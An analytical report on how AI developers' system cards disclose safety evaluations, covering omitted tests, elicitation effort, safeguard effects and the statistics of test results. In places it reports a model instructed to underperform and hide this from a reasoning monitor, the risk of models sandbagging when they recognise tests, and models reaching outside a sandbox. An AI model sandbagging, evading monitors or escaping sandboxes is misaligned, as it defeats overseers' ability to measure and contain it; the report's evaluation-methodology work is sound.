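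Developers rarely filled the gaps after release. Reuel and colleagues count 1,302 developer entries at release, or 87%, and 191 later, or 13%. But the 1,302 is 186 reports multiplied by seven categories, so it includes blanks. In fact, 873 of those entries were blank, which leaves 429 with any content. If all 191 later entries had some content, about 69% of what developers reported came at release. The later reports tended to be more thorough, but some were very late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after its release, long after people had decided whether to use it.

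On average, developers' reports scored 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison favors the outside evaluations because the researchers searched for them by topic. An outside study that didn't cover privacy did not lower the privacy average, but a developer that reported nothing on privacy scored zero. The study also left out biosecurity and similar subjects, and it scored whether developers reported something, not the quality of the tests, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers have more reason to report those because their own safety frameworks depend on them.

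### Finding gaps by comparison

A reader without a list of tests can make a rough one from the developer's safety framework. If the framework names a risk and the report has no result for it, the omission is serious, because the developer has already said the risk affects its decisions.

xAI's first card shows how this works. In the framework it published alongside the card, xAI set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, and it had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted soon afterward, points out that xAI never said whether it had met the second condition. Anyone with both documents could have found that gap without technical training. The critique also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If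 so, a perfect match between framework and report would still leave that risk untested.

Readers can sometimes find risks missing from a company's framework by looking at competitors' reports. xAI's Grok 4.20 card covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's ratings omit manipulation, and xAI's list of dual-use capabilities omits self-improvement. These omissions don't prove that either company failed to test for the missing risk, since results may appear under another heading, but a regulator can ask each company about it.

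A competitor's test also shows that the test is feasible and that a company can publish something about it. Mowshowitz often made such comparisons. He wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack many things found in Anthropic's. He noted in his review of the GPT-5.5 card that its bias section had a single metric, which compared responses to users with male and female names. He also doubted OpenAI's test of prompt injection, because GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 99.8% seemed too high for a realistic test. He turned to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which had its own figure for the same OpenAI model. He would like every developer to run every test that any of them runs. This would make omissions obvious, but it would be expensive, and some tests don't suit every product.

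Comparing a report with the developer's own framework or with competitors' reports reveals missing topics much more easily than missing results. If a developer ran three biology tests and published only the two with reassuring results, its report would still have a biology section, and neither comparison would show that a third test existed.

### Reasons for leaving results out

Developers have given several reasons for omitting tests or reports, and a sentence or two in the report could address most of them. If a release is minor, the developer can say so, identify the earlier card that applies and list what it retested. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that the safeguards were largely the same as for GPT-5. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the testing as largely similar to Grok 4's. In a comment on o3-pro reproduced in Mahajan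 and the colleague's post, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it wasn't a good use of time, "they should just say that".

A developer has good reason to withhold details of a weapons test if they might help attackers, and to keep test questions private if they might leak into training data. But these risks don't usually justify hiding that the test took place. The developer can name the subject and say that it is withholding the result, or have an outside body vouch for it, as STREAM allows. In rare cases even naming the subject may give something away, but the major developers already announce that they test whether their models can help with biological weapons.

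Some of the developers and evaluators whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed blamed gaps in testing on a lack of good tests or of staff to run them. A report can also give this kind of reason in a sentence: "We did not test for this risk because we know of no reliable method." Readers would then know that a missing result means no test was run, and other researchers would know where a method is needed.

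A short statement is least likely to help when a company leaves out a result to protect its reputation, because the company is unlikely to admit this in a system card. One interviewee at a for-profit company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies "just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations are often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Ten interviews are too few to show how common such motives are.

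A regulator could still ask the developer to confirm in writing that it has listed every safety test it ran on the model, including those whose results it is withholding. An honest developer could do this with little effort. A developer that had dropped a bad result would have to disclose that the test existed or make a false statement, which a regulator can investigate far more easily than an omission.

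## How hard the developer tried: prompts, tools, attempts and compute

A developer that lists every test it ran can still publish scores that nobody can interpret, like the 12% that Developers A and B both reported. Elicitation consists of a series of choices, most of which shift the score in a predictable direction. The table lists the main choices. Developers measure how much computing a model did on a task in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

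| Choice | Usual effect on the score | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An unfinished version may score lower than the released one | Which version the developer tested, and what changed afterward |
| Safeguards | Refusals lower it | Whether safeguards were on, and how the developer scored refusals |
| Prompts | Better instructions raise it | How many prompts staff tried, and on which tasks they tuned them |
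| Tools | Useful tools raise it | Which tools the model had, including internet access |
| Task-specific training | Practice on similar tasks raises it | Whether the developer trained the model for the task, and on how much data |
| Attempts | More attempts raise it if one success is enough | The number of attempts and the rule for combining them |
| Token or money budget | A larger budget usually raises it, up to a point | The limit, and whether the score was still rising there |
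| Time allowed | More time raises it on long tasks | The limit, and how many runs reached it |

Weak elicitation takes less time and money than strong elicitation and makes a model look less dangerous, so a developer in a hurry gets a more reassuring result.

OpenAI says in its GPT-6 Astra card that its capability results are a lower bound. Its staff tried several kinds of prompts and tool set-ups, but more prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal abilities they missed. A lower bound can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but to rule one out, readers need to know roughly how much higher the true figure could be. They can only judge that from an account of what the developer tried.

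### Prompts, tools and training

Meta's cybersecurity tests are an extreme example of how much basic tools can change a score. Meta's models scored low on its CyberSecEval 2 suite, and Meta concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. When other researchers reran the tests and let the model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of the suite, Meta listed the lack of both aids as a limitation but kept the same method.

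The effect can be large even when both testers are competent. RE-Bench is METR's test of AI research engineering, on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on a subset of RE-Bench and the older Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21. But METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 with the older model on the same subset. The two organizations' results for the older model differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic reported between the two models.

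Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce. Readers therefore know not to compare the numbers, but they don't know which is closer to the model's real ability. If METR had better prompts and tools, Anthropic's 0.24 badly understates what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do. If the two organizations combined their runs in different ways, the gap may have little to do with elicitation. The reason for the gap mattered because Anthropic had concluded that the model couldn't do software engineering tasks that take people two to eight hours.

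A developer can make this kind of problem easier to assess by publishing scores from both set-ups. Anthropic did so in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after it updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' thinking and effort settings. The update moved Claude Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which is plausible for shifts of three or four points. Readers can see how much the set-up alone changed the scores.

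In trials with human participants, elicitation also depends on the user's skill. When Anthropic had its staff scientists try to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1, they found they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations also caught more of its errors. In another exercise, Anthropic's partner paired PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models, which is a more serious attempt to find the limit of the model's capabilities than giving biologists only a chat window. A report on such a trial should therefore describe the participants' experience with AI as well as their scientific qualifications.

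Task-specific training is harder to interpret. OpenAI lists fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) among the things that could raise its models' scores. An attacker who can only send prompts to a company's servers may be unable to fine-tune the model, but someone who stole its weights (the numbers that define it) could. Whether a developer should test with fine-tuning depends on which attackers it is worried about, so the report should specify those as well.

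All of this assumes that a model does its best once it has good prompts and tools. To test what happens otherwise, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own. But a model that recognizes an evaluation could choose to underperform, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried.

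### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The calculation for Developer B's ten tries applies to any task. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2, this chance is 0.20 for one attempt, 0.67 for five and 0.89 for ten. A developer could truthfully report any of these as the model's score.

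The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker needs only one working exploit and can tell immediately whether it works, so the chance of at least one success is the right measure. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out which of ten answers was correct, so the success rate on a single attempt matters more.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. It reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. But by mid-2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models only one attempt on tests of AI research ability. Google DeepMind had done the same on its only test of this kind and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score, changing only the counting rule to allow several attempts, and got about 0.72.

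More recent results show how the rule affects comparisons between models. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, gave it ten long hacking scenarios. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine of them at least once, against six for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it look 50% more capable. Its average success rate was 59%, which was 32 points higher than Sol's and more than twice as high.

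The formula overstates success when it is applied to an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model's average success rate is 20%, but it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others. After ten attempts it will have solved about 99% of the first half and none of the second, or 50% overall rather than the 89% the formula gives. Extra attempts add less and less on easy tasks and nothing on impossible ones, so as long as attempts are independent, the formula's result is an upper limit on the overall success rate.

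VentureBeat reported that attackers targeting Claude Opus 4.5 in a coding setting succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. The formula would have predicted more than 99% with 100 attempts. It fails here partly because some targets are presumably much harder than others, and partly because the attempts weren't independent. They came from campaigns of up to 200 attempts that used reinforcement learning, and an attacker that learns from its failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Still, the formula's prediction was much closer to the 63.0% than the single-attempt rate was.

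Counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds is also a poor rule for multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. One alternative is to take the model's most common answer over many attempts. OpenAI lists a consensus of 32 answers as the measure for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on a four-option biology test, and a single attempt on its other three tests at that level. These are two cheaper models it added to the Astra card in September. Their scores on the biology test aren't directly comparable with those on the other three, because the number of attempts differs.

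Developers could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task. If a model succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task solved in two of ten attempts, the chance for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Readers could calculate this for every task and average the results, without assuming that all the tasks are equally hard.

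### Tokens and time

A model that writes more tokens can try more approaches and check more of its work. OpenAI accounts for this on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program operates without its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.2% with four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol, counting all four attempts. Readers can therefore rule out a larger token budget as the reason Astra scored higher.

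The token budget can determine which model looks more capable. In ExploitGym, models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. At similar token counts, GPT-6 Sol succeeded more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum, 30.3% against 22.1%, by using many more tokens. The maximum scores alone would suggest that the older model was better at exploiting flaws, while scores at a fixed low budget would suggest the opposite. OpenAI plots success against tokens, so readers can see both results.

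Long tasks also need time. In an expert-supervised test, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with internet access and up to 64 copies of the model working as subagents. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had stopped the test after a day. The experts then found that the tested build lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release.

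That test probably still understates what a skilled attacker could do with the model. OpenAI wanted to measure what Astra could do on its own, so it barred the experts from offering ideas or steering the research. OpenAI notes that in most real work of this kind, a human researcher directs the model and keeps it out of dead ends.

The UK AI Security Institute also allows large budgets. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 5 on simulated attacks against whole computer networks, with 100 million tokens per attempt, according to Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card*, which cites Anthropic's card for the model. Opus 5 completed one of the simulations in 8 of 10 attempts. A result at one budget can't show how quickly scores rise with computing power, or whether they would rise further at a billion tokens. Readers need results at several budgets for that, such as those in OpenAI's plots.

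More effort doesn't always improve a model's score. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 card to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at the "high" effort setting, not "max". A developer that tests only at the highest setting can miss a model's best result. On an easy test, extra effort may make no difference. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting known flaws, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra can recall old vulnerabilities. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled.

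Readers also depend on the developer to state the budget correctly. Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had compared that score with a competitor's result at a million tokens would have wrongly assumed that the budgets were equal.

### What two recent cards disclose

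In spring 2025, none of the three major developers fully described how it elicited its models' capabilities in biology tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, include many of these details, but they are spread across the descriptions of separate tests.

| Choice | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Standard and "helpful-only" versions on several biology tests | Earlier helpful-only version for red-teaming and some CB-1 tests; final version for automated CB-2 tests |
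| Tools | Varies by test; Python and web search for predicting how well virus shells assemble | Extended thinking, web search and research tools for most human participants in biology trials |
| Attempts | Five on ExploitBench; one and four on SRE-Bench | Virology score averaged over all trials |
| Time | 29 hours plus 12 on a browser; up to 12 on an operating system | 16 hours for teams in a biology exercise |
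| Effort spent attacking safeguards | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated attacks | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests by Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers |

A helpful-only version is one that the developer has prepared without the usual refusals.

The figures for time and effort measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Astra ran for 29 hours, people worked with Mythos 5.1 for 16 hours, and the GPU-hours measure computing by the model under attack. None of these figures shows how long staff spent improving prompts and tools before a capability test. Readers would most like to know that, because a model can run for 29 hours with a poor set-up.

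The disclosures can also be confusing. At the start of its findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later it explains that refusals had interfered with red-teaming, human trials and the automated CB-1 tests, so several of those scores come from an earlier helpful-only version. The two statements conflict unless "this section" means something narrower than it appears to. A regulator who read only the first statement would be wrong about which version produced some of the most important results.

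OpenAI also discloses a change that could lower scores. To assess AI self-improvement, it uses PostTrainBench, in which a model tries to improve another model through further training, but it allows five hours instead of the standard ten. OpenAI judged that Astra fell short of its High threshold in this area, so a regulator would have good reason to ask how much the score rises with the full ten hours.

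### Testing with and without safeguards

Testing a model without its safeguards helps estimate how much harm it could help cause if someone bypassed them, while testing it with safeguards shows how hard they are to bypass. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish both sets of results, and found that most were publishing only one or neither.

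They tried the approach on four models of the time. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on the knowledge questions, with 70% to 75% correct, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, though it answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly.

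A report that covered only knowledge would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, and one that covered only refusals would have done the same for o1 and Gemini. The difference between o1 and Gemini would matter a lot if someone found a way around the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily, and harmless questions are an imperfect substitute for testing an unprotected model, so the study is more useful for illustrating the method than for judging the four models.

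Whether a model's score passes a threshold can depend on how refusals are counted. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, with an expert score of 80% as the threshold. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. If OpenAI had published only the first figure, Astra would have appeared to be well below the threshold because it had declined to answer about a quarter of the questions fully.

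Counting refusals as correct gives the highest score the model could have reached on the questions it faced, which is a sensible precaution when the aim is to rule out a capability. It is less useful for tracking progress. OpenAI warns that some of the large jumps in its adjusted biology scores came mostly from safety training that made Astra refuse more often, rather than from greater ability. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculation. On OpenAI's 60 questions, that method would give 38 correct out of 44, or 86%. The method assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but those may have been the hardest or the most dangerous.

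Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of these adjustments but may not produce the highest score. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra's standard version scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI used the higher figure. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Developers should therefore test both versions and report the better result.

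Safeguards can also affect scores on tests with no obvious connection to weapons. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but TechSpot reported that, in Anthropic's results, Fable scored 55.8% on a test of command-line coding and Mythos scored 60.9%.

### Independent tests of Claude Fable 5

The difference between a model and its protected version became a practical problem for outside testers when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen each prompt, intercepted questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an intercepted prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and in its coding product only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Testers who connected through the programming interface got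 a refusal, and could count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

Testers handled Fable 5's refusals in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, published a blended score that included Opus 4.8's answers for about 8% of tasks. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the substitute answers and one that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the substitute answers, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Neither number measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts every blocked question as wrong.

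A third approach was to score tasks separately depending on whether the safeguards intervened. Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks with checkable outcomes, found that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. This comparison is cleaner, but the tasks the safeguards let through may not be typical of the whole test.

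The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to share its private questions.

Outsiders faced the greatest obstacles in the areas where independent confirmation would be most valuable. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and Anthropic had not released the less restricted Mythos 5 to the public. Outsiders could check whether Fable 5's safeguards blocked their questions, but they couldn't repeat Anthropic's tests of what the model could do without those safeguards. Their results with the safeguards on might also soon be out of date, because Anthropic could adjust the classifiers at any time. Blocking these questions may well be the right policy for a public product, so the remedy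 is to give selected testers a version without the classifiers. Bowen and colleagues recommend this kind of access for government AI security institutes, under strict security.

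## Sample sizes, uncertainty and results of zero failures

Even a developer that gets the best out of its model can ask it only a limited number of questions. The score would be somewhat different with other questions or on another run. A 95% *confidence interval* shows how large these differences are likely to be. If developers calculated one for each of many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Much of the current advice on intervals for AI tests goes back to Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

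### Sampling error

*Sampling error* is the part of a score that depends on which questions happened to be in the test. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Anthropic's private bioweapons test in the Claude Opus 4 report had 33 questions. A score of 60% on a test of that length has an interval of about 17 points either way, from 43% to 77%. A regulator could not tell from this score whether the model could answer half of such questions or 70% of them. Halving an interval requires four times as many questions, so narrowing it to five points either way would take about 370, which is a lot of work if experts on biological weapons have to write and check each one.

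The usual formula is unreliable for short tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model makes no mistakes, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the interval has no width, even if the test had only five questions. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For *k* correct answers out of *n*, it is

(*k* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96/(*n* + 3.84) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)

The 95% confidence interval for 20 correct answers out of 33 runs from 44% to 75%. Analysts also often use the bootstrap, redrawing the results at random thousands of times and measuring how much the average moves. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, based on simulations of tests that size. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

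### Repeated runs and two kinds of accuracy

Models answer partly at random, so a model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Repeating the test averages out this noise but doesn't add any questions. *scBench* (2026), a test of whether models can analyze data on gene activity in single cells, handles this correctly. It has 394 tasks, and each model attempts each task three times. The researchers average the three results for each task and treat the 394 averages as their data. The interval is

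mean ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the averages and *t* is close to 1.96 on a test this long. It would be a mistake to treat the 1,182 runs as independent questions. If a model always solved the same tasks, the extra runs would add no information, but the interval would shrink by 42%.

The purpose of a score determines whether its uncertainty should account for the choice of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often conflate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in the test, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions that could have been included.

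The *scBench* interval suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so only the randomness of the answers matters. With *K* runs per question, and *s*ᵢ² for the variance between runs on question *i*, the interval is

mean ± 1.96 × √(Σ*s*ᵢ²/*K*)/*n*

Suppose a model takes the 33-question test ten times and always gets the same 20 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy, which covers only those 33 questions, is 61%, with no visible uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions too, could still be anywhere from 44% to 75%, and more runs would not narrow that range. A regulator nearly always needs generalized accuracy, since someone planning an attack will ask different questions from those in Anthropic's test. The interval applies only to similar questions and doesn't measure how well answers predict success in a laboratory.

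Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). As expected, intervals were wider for generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could truthfully announce a significant lead over a competitor even though that lead might disappear on new, similar questions.

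The analysis also showed that the common formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy by using a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. This method requires more assumptions about the data, but analysts can check some of them.

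The same method shows where the uncertainty comes from. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore be more useful on the logic task, and extra questions on the table task, which can't be seen from the average score. The method may not help with very short tests, however. Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues cover only right-or-wrong answers and acknowledge that tiny benchmarks limit any method of this type.

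An interval is therefore hard to interpret without a definition. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, gives GPT-5.4 a score of 61.0 with an interval from 57.1 to 64.9. It explains that the interval reflects the choice of examples, but not the randomness of the model's answers or later updates by the provider. This two-sentence explanation stops readers from assuming that a rerun next month would probably land in the same range.

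### Questions that resemble one another

All these formulas assume that questions are independent. Test writers often produce many questions from one template or several about the same experiment, and a model that fails one of them is likely to fail the others. The standard correction is the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of questions in a group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the interval becomes

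*p* ± 1.96 × √((1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Even a small correlation between prompts in the same group can greatly reduce how much information a test set provides. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. At that design effect, 520 prompts would contain about as much information as 153 independent ones.

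The experimental results used in Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's new biology tests for GPT-6.2, are probably not fully independent. In the test, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, according to the system card as quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Results from the same academic may share methods and subject matter. If their correlation were 0.3, the 21 results would be worth about 13 independent ones. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, so the company's conclusions may not depend much on it.

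Readers also need to know what the developer counted. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which would be more informative about real use because users receive individual responses.

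### Comparing two models

Developers often compare a new model with an old one on the same questions. If both find the same questions hard, looking at the differences question by question removes much of the sampling error. Suppose only the first model gets *a* of the questions right, and only the second gets *b* of them right. The difference between their scores is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, and its interval is

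(*a* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*)/*n*

If two models answer the same 100 questions and score 65 and 58, a comparison that ignores the pairing gives the first a lead of 7 points, plus or minus 13.5. If the models disagree on only nine questions, with the first right on eight and the second on one, the paired interval is 7 points plus or minus 5.7, so the lead is probably real. If they disagree on 41 questions, with the first right on 24 and the second on 17, the interval is 7 points plus or minus 12.5, and the lead could easily be chance. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell the cases apart when a developer publishes only the scores, even with an interval around each.

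With enough questions, a large difference is clear even without pairing the results. Help Net Security reported that in Anthropic's test of finding known software flaws, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The lead is 8.3 points, plus or minus 2.3. The margin would be wider if, for example, many of the flaws came from the same programs, but even a design effect of 3.4 would raise it only to 4.2 points.

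The sandbox test gives a less certain ranking. Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, a difference of about four scenarios out of more than 1,800. If each model ran each scenario once, the strongest evidence for Mythos 5.2 would be that the two models differed on only four scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did better on all of them. Even that would not be convincing, because a fair coin lands heads four times in a row with a probability of 1 in 16. The drop from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance.

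Detecting a reduction in rare failures takes especially large tests. Kaur calculates that a developer would need to test each model on about 3,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the chance is 23%. A finding of "no significant difference" between two models on a test that size is therefore weak evidence that they are equally safe.

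These calculations also take every grade as correct. Another language model often does the grading, and its errors may favor one of the models under test. Developers commonly defend an automated grader by showing that it agrees with people on a sample of answers. Arawjo found this inadequate: for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. A better approach is to have people grade some of the answers, estimate the automated grader's bias from those, and correct the overall score. The corrected score is

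grader's average on all answers + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the checked answers

The interval then has to include the uncertainty in both terms, so a report should state how many answers people checked.

### No failures in 100 trials

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 3%, 100 trials would produce no failures slightly less than 5% of the time. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so a developer that sees no failures in 100 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%.

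The exact one-sided bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 2.95% for 100 trials. The *rule of three* approximates it as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A two-sided exact interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.6% for 100 trials. Either figure is legitimate, but the report should specify which one it gives.

A bound of 3% is useful for common faults, such as inventing a citation, but nearly useless for rare catastrophic behavior. If a model gave real help with a weapon in one of every 10,000 relevant conversations, a test of 100 trials would find no failures 99% of the time, yet a million such conversations would contain about 100 failures. A developer would need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

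The bound also applies to real use only if the test prompts represent real use, as Kaur points out. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled the real queries less than a third as much as they resembled each other. This comparison is only partly relevant to weapons risk, because the queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. Attackers also look for a prompt that works and reuse it, rather than picking prompts at random.

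A result of zero failures is harder to generalize if the developer has just fixed a failure on the same test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a variant that refused every request. The fix worked on those requests, but requests on the same subject that OpenAI had not heard about would be a better test of how far it extends.

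### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur's preprint, published in July 2026, goes beyond upper bounds and asks how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The method compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, its harm rate is an elevated *p*ᵤ, and under the other it is an acceptable *p*ₛ. The *likelihood ratio* for a clean result is the chance of seeing it under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

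[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

A reader multiplies the previous odds that the model is unsafe by this likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, an elevated failure rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005, which gives a ratio of 0.77. A regulator who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the elevated rate a 44% chance after 520 responses without a failure.

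If both rates are ten times as high, the ratio falls to 0.07 and the regulator's 50% falls to about 7%, so the same test is much more informative. Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks work for common harms, and that a developer can calculate before running a test which harms are too rare for it to be informative.

| What the developer wants from a clean result | Prompts needed at a harm rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
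|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model has this rate rather than half of it | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model with this rate would pass | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut those odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

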